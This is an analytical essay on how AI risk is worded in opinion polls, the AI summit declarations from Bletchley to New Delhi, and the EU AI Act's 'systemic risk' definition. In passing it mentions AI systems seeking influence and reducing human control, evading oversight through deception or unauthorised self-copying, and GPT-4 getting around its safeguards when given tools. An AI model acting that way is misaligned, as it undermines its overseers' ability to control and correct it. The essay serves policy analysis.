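Other polls seem to show that "extinction" makes people more sceptical than vaguer phrases do. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of adults told Yahoo News and YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The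 word cannot account for the whole gap, because 47.9 per cent of participants in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) agreed in 2023 that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", 21 points more than in the 2026 poll, which also asked about extinction. Part of the reason may be that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

The highest figures come from September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) takes its headline figure from a poll by Public First for Politico. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state outlet, 17 per cent thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and another 46 per cent saw a large or moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent might well call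 that "moderate". Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". This wording is much easier to agree with than YouGov's, because AI could threaten human survival without ending it.

Many people's views on the subject are also unsettled. In the Yahoo poll, 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central reports that 61 per cent of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 per cent must have said both.

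### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Bostrom and Ord set extinction apart from any disaster that allows recovery. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether ordinary people agree. They adapted the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to 100. Anyone who chose the second regarded extinction as uniquely bad.

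Only 23 per cent of the British sample and 19 per cent of the American sample chose the second step. When people read that survivors could rebuild and go on to a long future, the shares rose to 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States. When they read that this future would be free of war and misery, the shares were 77 and 67 per cent. Most people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause chose the second step without any prompting.

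Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences. Hoes and Gilardi's results are consistent with this, since their participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about as high as that of immediate ones. To a specialist, a politician who replaces "extinction" with "catastrophe" has dropped the most important part of the warning. Most listeners may hardly notice the change if they imagine a catastrophe that kills billions. The word alone does not guarantee that they will, since SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for it.

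Schubert and colleagues did not mention AI in their scenarios, and they described each outcome instead of comparing labels. Researchers could test the labels directly by asking half a sample about "extinction" from AI and the other half about "catastrophe", with everything else the same. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) still list comparing extinction with lesser catastrophes as future work.

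### From a worry to a priority

The 2023 statement called for priority, but people can worry about a risk without prioritising it. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

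The researchers also tried to change people's priorities. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction clearer, and the median probability at which participants would put extinction first fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Yet when the same people chose between preventing extinction and addressing issues such as healthcare, their answers were almost the same as the control group's. A short course in weighing probability against severity did not change priorities either. A changed belief that has so little effect later in the same questionnaire is unlikely to change a vote by itself.

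Jain's poll suggests the same about real politics. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The poll came before the warnings of September 2026, which may have raised the share who would name it. Public support for regulation does not seem to depend on fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent).

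The claim about institutions is largely untested. To test it, researchers would have to track research grants, parliamentary time and regulators' staffing before and after the May 2023 statement, and estimate what would have happened without it. The speeches by von der Leyen and Sunak do not show whether the claim is true, since only von der Leyen went on to call for a law, the AI Act, which also covers everyday harms.

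Legislators also face constraints that survey participants don't. They need a majority, and they may accept a weaker term because it wins over a reluctant ally or because a court can apply it, whatever the public thinks of the stronger term.

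## How did governments come to write "serious, even catastrophic, harm"?

When governments negotiate a joint text, they need wording that all of them will accept. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a joint declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. They described the gravest harms as "serious, even catastrophic". None of the declarations from the next three summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, repeated the phrase, and the New Delhi text of February 2026 did not contain the word "risk".

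### Reading the sentence

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" arising from "the most significant capabilities of these AI models".

Most of these words made the sentence easier to sign. "Potential" doesn't specify a probability, and neither had the 2023 statement. "Serious, even catastrophic" covers a range of harm without a figure for where either word begins, so one reader could picture a cyberattack on hospitals and another the end of humanity. "Deliberate or unintentional" covers both the fear that a terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen and the fear that an AI system might escape its developers' control.

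The end of the sentence limits the claim to "these AI models", which means frontier models and some specialised systems that could do similar harm. Frontier models are defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The sentence therefore does not apply to, for example, a biased program that screens tenants.

Such programs do appear elsewhere in the declaration, which opens with AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice and acknowledges "significant risks" in these "domains of daily life". The signatories call fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, among other issues, "critically important". They call the risks of misuse and loss of control at the frontier "substantial", and say only harm from the most capable models may be "catastrophic". The adjectives suggest a ranking by severity, but the signatories affirmed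 that both groups of risks were urgent and did not say which was more so.

Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the text, although the host, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the 2023 extinction statement in full a week earlier.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

Britain circulated a draft dated 16 October, and journalists obtained it. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes several passages that differ from the final version.

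| Draft, 16 October 2023 | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

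"Catastrophic" was therefore the hosts' own word, and it survived the negotiations. Nothing in the leaked passages suggests that Britain tried for "extinction" and had to settle for "catastrophic". The word "dangerous" was in the draft but appears nowhere in the final text. The change from "significant" to "serious" harm may be only stylistic, since the final text uses "significant" for the capabilities and needed another adjective for the harm.

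The third change matters most. The draft described AI systems that might pursue influence for themselves, whereas the final text attributes intentions only to people and warns that a system may fail to follow them. A government that found the idea of power-seeking software absurd could accept the final wording. The UK government's press release on the declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still calls the capabilities "potentially dangerous", probably because officials had written it from the earlier draft.

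### Who could accept what

Before the talks began, British officials had chosen two categories of risk to discuss, misuse and loss of control, and named them in the briefing paper *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Sunak's chief negotiator, Matt Clifford, said in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford* that the hosts always expected the global agreement to be "thin" and planned closer cooperation among Western countries alongside it.

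Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission wanted a process for international cooperation on frontier AI and wanted the result to fit the EU's own AI legislation. The final text twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording suited both the EU, which was about to adopt a detailed law, and countries that had no plans for one.

The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, questioned what counted as an extreme risk, though she did not object to the focus on such risks. Michael Frank recounts in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that she described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" In Bostrom's scheme that harm is personal, at the opposite end of the scale from an existential risk. Harris was using the word's prestige to argue for attention to the everyday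 harms that had worried critics of the 2023 statement.

China was easier to persuade than the British had expected. Clifford compared the talks in Beijing to "pushing on an open door" and found that Chinese researchers already worried about the same things as Western ones, including AI systems that copy themselves and help with biological or nuclear weapons. He thought the timing had helped. China felt behind in AI because of American restrictions on chip exports, and he was not sure even this limited agreement would have been possible six months later. At the summit, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for cooperation against the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

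ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that Wu also wanted developing countries to have a greater voice. The declaration promises support for "development-orientated approaches" and for closing the digital divide. Frank counts nine countries at the summit, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, that belonged to none of the three main international forums already discussing AI. The declaration's promises gave these countries something besides a warning about a technology that few of them were building.

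The public record does not show how governments bargained over individual words. Clifford does not say who objected to "dangerous", or whether any government proposed "existential". The leaked passages don't show whether the paragraph on daily life was in the British draft or was added later. The word "existential" did come up in the discussions, but as a reassurance. Frank quotes the summit's official summary, according to which current systems "do not present an existential risk".

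### Seoul: a weaker word with more content

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in May 2024, and it produced two main government texts. The Australian government reproduces both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which refers only to a "broad range of risks". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement about "severe risks".

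The ministers were much more specific about what "severe" meant, though the word sounds milder than "catastrophic". They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. The first was the ability to give non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and the second was a capability or "propensity" to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. By including the second kind, the ministers restored much of what the Bletchley negotiators had removed. The word "propensity" describes what a system tends to do without implying that it wants anything.

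The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", meaning without adequate precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, linked these thresholds to promises 16 companies had made in Seoul the day before. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would decide where risks became severe.

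China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes. Neither MLex nor the British government gives a reason. China's absence does not prove that it would accept a vague "catastrophic" but not a "severe" with thresholds attached, because Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and were missing from the Seoul list.

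### Paris and New Delhi: the risks disappear

France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to investment, jobs and energy. The summit's February 2025 statement (published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) praises the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The only risks it names are those "to information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content. It does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

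Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, for what CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* calls "very different reasons". The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity and diversity. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see anything in the statement that his government disagreed with. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the Paris list.

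In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, describes the change of mood. The opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and JD Vance, the new American vice-president, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

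That demand cannot fully explain the mild wording. The published statement mentions the environment and the United Nations, so the organisers did not simply follow American instructions. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft dated three days before the summit opened, and its paragraph on safety matches the final version word for word. American pressure may have shaped earlier drafts, but the French organisers had their own reasons to prefer a summit about opportunity.

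A year later in New Delhi, governments avoided the whole vocabulary. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". The closest it comes to a warning is a statement that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". It describes the summit's practical initiatives as voluntary, and several also as non-binding. The embassy lists 87 signatory countries, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 soon afterwards.

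This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the text. Britain's acceptance is hard to reconcile with its complaint in Paris, since the New Delhi declaration is no more specific about national security. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from the week before, already had the same security section, so delegates did not remove a stronger passage at the last minute.

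| Text | Strongest wording on risk | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "severe risks" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | No | No | Yes |
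| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three countries endorsed both the text with the strongest word and the text with no risk word, so the table does not show a simple rule that weaker words attract more support. Neither text defines a danger precisely or includes a promise to set a limit.

### What followed from a text that bound nobody

In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network and meet again. They did all three, although only partly because of the declaration.

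The summit had the least influence on the AI safety institutes, which test new models for governments. Sunak announced the British institute before the summit, and the United States announced its own during it. The UK government recorded in May 2024 that Japan and Singapore had followed. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU then agreed to develop an international network for AI safety science that would link the national projects.

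The International AI Safety Report came more directly from the summit. Documents accompanying the British draft proposed that experts nominated by the participating countries regularly survey existing research. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul and a full one before Paris. The report, which uses "systemic" in a sense of its own, gave governments a common account of the evidence without requiring them to agree on policy. Even so, the Paris organisers gave it little prominence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that it was discussed in a back room.

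The summits also continued, but the key word in their titles changed from "safety" at the first to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would also change its name, to the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a narrower scope than the government had promised in November 2023, when it said the institute would look at "the range of risks posed by AI".

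"Security" usually implies an attacker, so it fits a terrorist using a chatbot better than a system that escapes control without anyone intending harm. But the government did not abandon the second danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle's view that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The change mainly affected the everyday harms that the Bletchley text had placed beside the frontier risks. In the Paris statement, less than a week earlier, another of the first summit's main backers had done roughly the opposite, keeping jobs, inequality and the information environment and leaving out weapons and loss of control.

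### Agreement, or the appearance of it?

Early commentators disagreed about the value of the Bletchley Declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the summit's progress "a major diplomatic achievement", while the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* saw "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Carnegie's praise rests partly on the claim that China, India and Brazil signed a commitment to test models before deployment. But the declaration gives developers a strong responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing", without committing any government to make them test.

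The case for the vague wording is that China might not have signed a more exact text. Clifford accepts that the result was small, but argues that agreed language gives later negotiators something to build on, especially if the balance of power has changed by then. He also argues that the summit encouraged unofficial contacts between Chinese and Western experts. The draft partly supports him, since the British kept their main word by giving up more vivid ones.

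Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among people who feared extinction, people who thought the dangers exaggerated, and people like himself who saw a series of separate and manageable problems. All of them could accept "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" because each could decide how much weight to give "potential". Martin still judged the summit a success, since it had created a framework and a group of officials who would keep meeting.

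The later texts suggest that the governments had agreed to study the danger without agreeing on how grave it was. Studying it was worth doing and did not require them to agree on how likely a catastrophe was. Clifford had hoped that the written words would carry over into a less favourable period, but they mostly did not. Fifteen months later the Paris statement praised the Bletchley summit without repeating its warning, and no government had to explain why. The Paris statement also left out the plan for thresholds, the one proposal that could have given "severe" a practical meaning.

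Some participants had wanted stronger language from the beginning. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, cites a report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contained to deal with AI's "existential risk to humanity". This was not China's official position, but it shows that the disagreement over wording was not simply between China and the West.

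Others were glad that the text was no stronger. Rashik Parmar, head of the British computing society BCS, welcomed its attention to disinformation, which he considered more pressing than "speculation about existential risk" (ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*). Martin, who had worked in cybersecurity, was cautious because of that field's history. Governments once warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single devastating computer attack, and he thought these warnings drew effort away from the ordinary software flaws behind years of theft and disruption.

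Ó hÉigeartaigh had said in 2023 that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps. After Paris he advised against trying to restore the Bletchley agenda at the next summit, because a text covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms together would be weak on all of them. He proposed separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, starting with the countries that have the expertise to test them. He argued that a narrower agenda would need less regulation across society and so might be more likely to win American support.

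## Why did the EU choose "systemic risk", and how does its definition work?

Five weeks after the Bletchley summit, the European Union's legislators agreed on the AI Act, which, unlike the summit texts, places duties on AI companies. For developers of the most capable models, the heaviest of those duties depend on the term "systemic risk". The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not include this category in its original 2021 proposal for the Act. Negotiators added it late because they needed a way to regulate models that did not fit the proposal's structure.

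### Models without a single use

The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, placed strict requirements on "high-risk" uses in fields such as healthcare and the courts, and required only transparency for some others. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, recalls that the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of applications to be high-risk. Most duties fell on whoever sold the finished system, and the developer of the underlying model only had to cooperate.

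This works for a program that screens job applicants, because its maker knows the use in advance. A large language model can screen applicants, write poems and explain chemistry, and its developer cannot know what each customer will do with it. If the law classifies systems only by use, such a model fits either no category or all of them.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed its approach to general-purpose AI as its presidency passed from one country to the next. Slovenia excluded it from the law, France extended some of the high-risk requirements to it, and the Czech presidency left the details for later. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that would let developers avoid regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use.

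The European Parliament took longer, so it could take ChatGPT into account. Its text of 14 June 2023 regulated the models themselves, then usually called foundation models. Their developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. The text did not separate the few most powerful models from the rest.

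### Three governments object

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed that separation. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* describes Spain's plan for stricter rules on "high-impact" foundation models. Gulf News likened the tiers to those of the Digital Services Act.

France, Germany and Italy opposed the plan. In a joint paper that Euractiv (2023) obtained, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish data sheets about their models, including the results of bias studies (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*). The three governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" (quoted in TechInformed).

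They had commercial reasons too. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's note, attributes the position to pressure from domestic AI companies. France had a prominent one in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The argument still deserves an answer, since a model does harm only when someone uses it. But if a model can help someone design a weapon, every product built on it may pass that ability on, and the maker of a travel app can do little to prevent this. Only the model's developer can test for the problem once and fix it for every product.

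On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and introduced codes of practice for models "with systemic risks". The Spanish presidency then set out detailed wording in a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The final round of talks began on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe thought that Parliament's approach had prevailed, because the rules were binding. The three governments got their codes, but only as a way to comply with those rules.

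### What changed between November and the final law

| | Note of 28 November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "Systemic risk at Union level" | "Systemic risk" |
| Effect | Potential for "serious negative impact on products, capital and services and the society as a whole" | "Significant impact on the Union market", through reach or through harm |
| Interests named | National security, public policy, public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
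| Spread | Not mentioned | Must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" |
| Training compute that creates a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Business users | 10,000 create a presumption of market impact, enough for classification | One factor in decisions on individual models |

The most visible change is the tenfold cut in the compute threshold, from 10^26 to 10^25. Kutterer, a lawyer who had worked on AI policy at Microsoft, reports that negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. A research paper of July 2023 had used 10^26 as a simple cut-off for models that might be dangerous enough to regulate. Kutterer found no explanation of how 10^25 related to danger, and the choice looks more like a bargain than a calculation. Carey cites research by Epoch AI that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.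 At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the lower threshold covered models roughly that much earlier.

The business-user test also stopped being automatic. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relying on Euractiv, reported on 7 December that negotiators had moved the number of business users to an annex of criteria for individual decisions. Their reason is not public, but the old test fitted badly with a risk that is supposed to come from unusual capabilities, because a mediocre model with 10,000 business customers would have met it.

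The final definition added safety and fundamental rights to the list of protected interests. Both were in Parliament's June text but missing from the November definition. "National security" became "public security", probably because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The final definition also replaced "serious" with the milder "significant", so a smaller impact can qualify.

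The November text also defined a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as a model with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it. This made ignorance about such models an explicit reason to regulate them. The final Act contains no equivalent definition.

### The definition, piece by piece

The final wording is in Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces with the Act's other definitions. It is one dense sentence with four parts.

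**The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.** Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves, without any amendment to the law. "Specific" is harder to interpret. Kutterer reviewed the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, including disinformation, bias and help with weapons, and observed that most had already appeared in smaller models. The new one was that GPT-4 could find ways around its own safeguards when connected to other tools. It makes more sense to read "specific" as covering risks that greater capabilities create or make substantially worse, because limiting it to risks found only in the most advanced models would exclude most of the dangers that worried legislators.

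**The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market".** This would surprise a reader who knows the 2023 extinction statement. As the definition is worded, even damage to public health counts because of its effect on the market. In practice the requirement excludes little, since any disaster large enough to matter would disrupt trade.

**The impact must come from the models' reach or from harm.** The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable" and can affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Kutterer paraphrases the December compromise as requiring reach *and* such harm, but the final text has "or". Wide reach can therefore be enough on its own, though there must still be some potential harm, because Article 3(2) defines every "risk" as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This means the EU's term, unlike most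 in this field, includes likelihood, at least formally, but it sets no minimum probability. Companies could argue that a disaster with no precedent is speculation and therefore not "reasonably foreseeable".

**The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".** The value chain runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. If a hospital, a bank and a school all rely on software built on the same model, one flaw in the model can affect all three. This resembles the contagion that bank supervisors fear, except that the hospital and the bank need not deal with each other. The phrase fits some dangers poorly. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, the disease spreads from person to person, and only the model's ability to help spreads along the value chain.

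None of the four parts of the definition sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so a risk can be systemic whether it threatens to kill thousands of people or only to interfere with the conduct of an election.

### How a model gets the label

A company can use the European Commission's *Article 51*, rather than that sentence, to find out whether the law covers its model. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once the total computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with numbers such as 3.7 or 0.02. Carey and Kutterer both at times describe the threshold as operations per second, but it is a total, not a rate.

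The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data as well as for the main training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It describes compute as one of the "approximations" of what a model can do. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a model's abilities may become clear only after release.

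European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the model exists.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks.
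3. The Commission examines the arguments. If they are not well enough supported, it rejects them and the classification stands.
4. If the developer stays silent, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, the company's arguments must rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For instance, a developer might show that it used an enormous amount of computation inefficiently and that its model performs far below the leading ones. A promise that customers will use a powerful model responsibly would not be enough.

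Kutterer notes that the Digital Services Act includes no such right, so a platform that disputes its designation has to go to court, as Amazon did. The right was based on another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which lets large technology companies argue that they are not "gatekeepers". Kutterer suspects that legislators allowed such arguments because so little was known about the risks of very capable models.

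The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in the annex, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Six months after designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. Under Article 52, developers whose models qualified through the compute presumption don't have this option.

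The recital still reflects the November draft. It refers to "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as a separate ground for classification, which Article 51 no longer includes. When a recital conflicts with an article of an EU law, the article prevails, so reach now matters for classification mainly when the Commission designates a model.

The procedure classifies models by their capabilities, and the word "risk" appears mainly in the name of the resulting category. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide by its research service, the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The label has immediate consequences. For example, Fortune (2023) reported that models with systemic risk would not benefit from the Act's exemption for open-source models.

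### What recital 110 adds

The definition is too abstract for a developer to learn from it what to look for. The European Commission's *Recital 110* provides examples. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health, effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

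Loss of control is also among them, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration uses exactly these words, which diplomats had softened to win signatures. They are now part of an explanation that European judges may consult. Article 3(65) does not mention control, but a developer that wanted to ignore the danger would still have to explain why the legislature had named it.

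The list ends with the risk that a single event sets off a chain reaction whose harm could extend to a whole city, community or field of activity. This part of the recital is the closest to the financial meaning of "systemic". It is also the only part that indicates scale, and a city is far smaller than the whole of humanity. But the examples are expressly "not limited to" those listed, so larger disasters are not excluded. An event that killed everyone would satisfy any reading of "negative effects on … the society as a whole", though lawyers would argue about whether it was reasonably foreseeable.

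Recital 110 classes self-replicating models as a systemic risk, along with bias and disinformation, which critics of the 2023 statement had accused its signatories of neglecting. The Bletchley Declaration had put these two groups of harms in separate paragraphs and used "catastrophic" for only one of them.

### Why the word suited the EU

The November note does not explain the choice of "systemic", but the word solved several problems. The most important was the objection from France, Germany and Italy that risk depends on use. Kutterer points out that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use. The word therefore let legislators regulate a model directly and still call the law "risk-based".

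The term was also familiar to EU officials, who had used it in financial law since 2010 and in the Digital Services Act since 2022. The November note contains draft recitals on how the AI Act and the Digital Services Act would fit together. If a very large platform built a model into its service, the platform's existing work on systemic risks would normally satisfy the AI Act too, unless significant new risks emerged. Using the same term in both laws made this arrangement easier to write. However, the systemic-risk duties in the Digital Services Act depend on how many users a service has, while a model with hardly any users can qualify under the AI Act because of the compute used to train it.

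The AI Act is also a law about the EU's single market, and the definition had to suit it. The wording of the November version is close to that of market law. "Products, capital and services" resembles the treaties' list of what may move freely between member states, and public policy and public health are among the traditional grounds for restricting that movement. "Extinction" would have looked out of place in such a text, as would a threshold number of deaths, which also wouldn't have covered harm to elections or fundamental rights.

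Time pressure and politics probably also contributed. Kutterer attributes the result to the pressure to finish, the "vigorous discussions about existential risks" of that year and the similarity to the Digital Services Act. Some politicians, including von der Leyen, had taken up the extinction warning, while others cared more about disinformation. Both groups could accept "systemic risk" without agreeing on which danger was more serious. "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" had served a similar purpose at Bletchley, but companies had no obligations that depended on what that phrase meant.

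### A stand-in for not knowing?

Carey thinks this flexibility is a fault. He sees "systemic risk" as a proxy for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and argues that the Act makes this uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the best existing models, without explaining to developers what makes them dangerous. The threshold of 10^25 operations doesn't explain this either, since a smaller model could create a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, and a larger one might create none. Kutterer had made a similar objection a year and a half earlier. He called the definitions tautological because capabilities count as high-impact if they are the most advanced, and risks count as systemic if they are specific to those capabilities.

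Carey makes a comparison with fishing rules. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Experts later warned that taking only the largest fish left a weaker breeding population. The law had turned a provisional scientific belief into a rule, and the belief changed. Knowledge about AI risk is much less settled than knowledge about fish was.

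Carey's other main complaint is that developers fill the gap themselves. They assess their own models and help to write the Code of Practice that explains how to do it. He expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure, and points to the code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that companies had to consider to an optional list. He also objects that the duties do not extend to products built on a model with systemic risk, even though the harm will usually occur through such products.

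The discarded November definition attributed the risk to the unpredictability of models' outputs, which supports Carey's diagnosis. But that doesn't mean the legislature should have waited, or that it could have written a much more exact definition. In 2023 nobody had a tested way to measure how dangerous a model was, so a precise list of harms would have reflected only what people feared that year.

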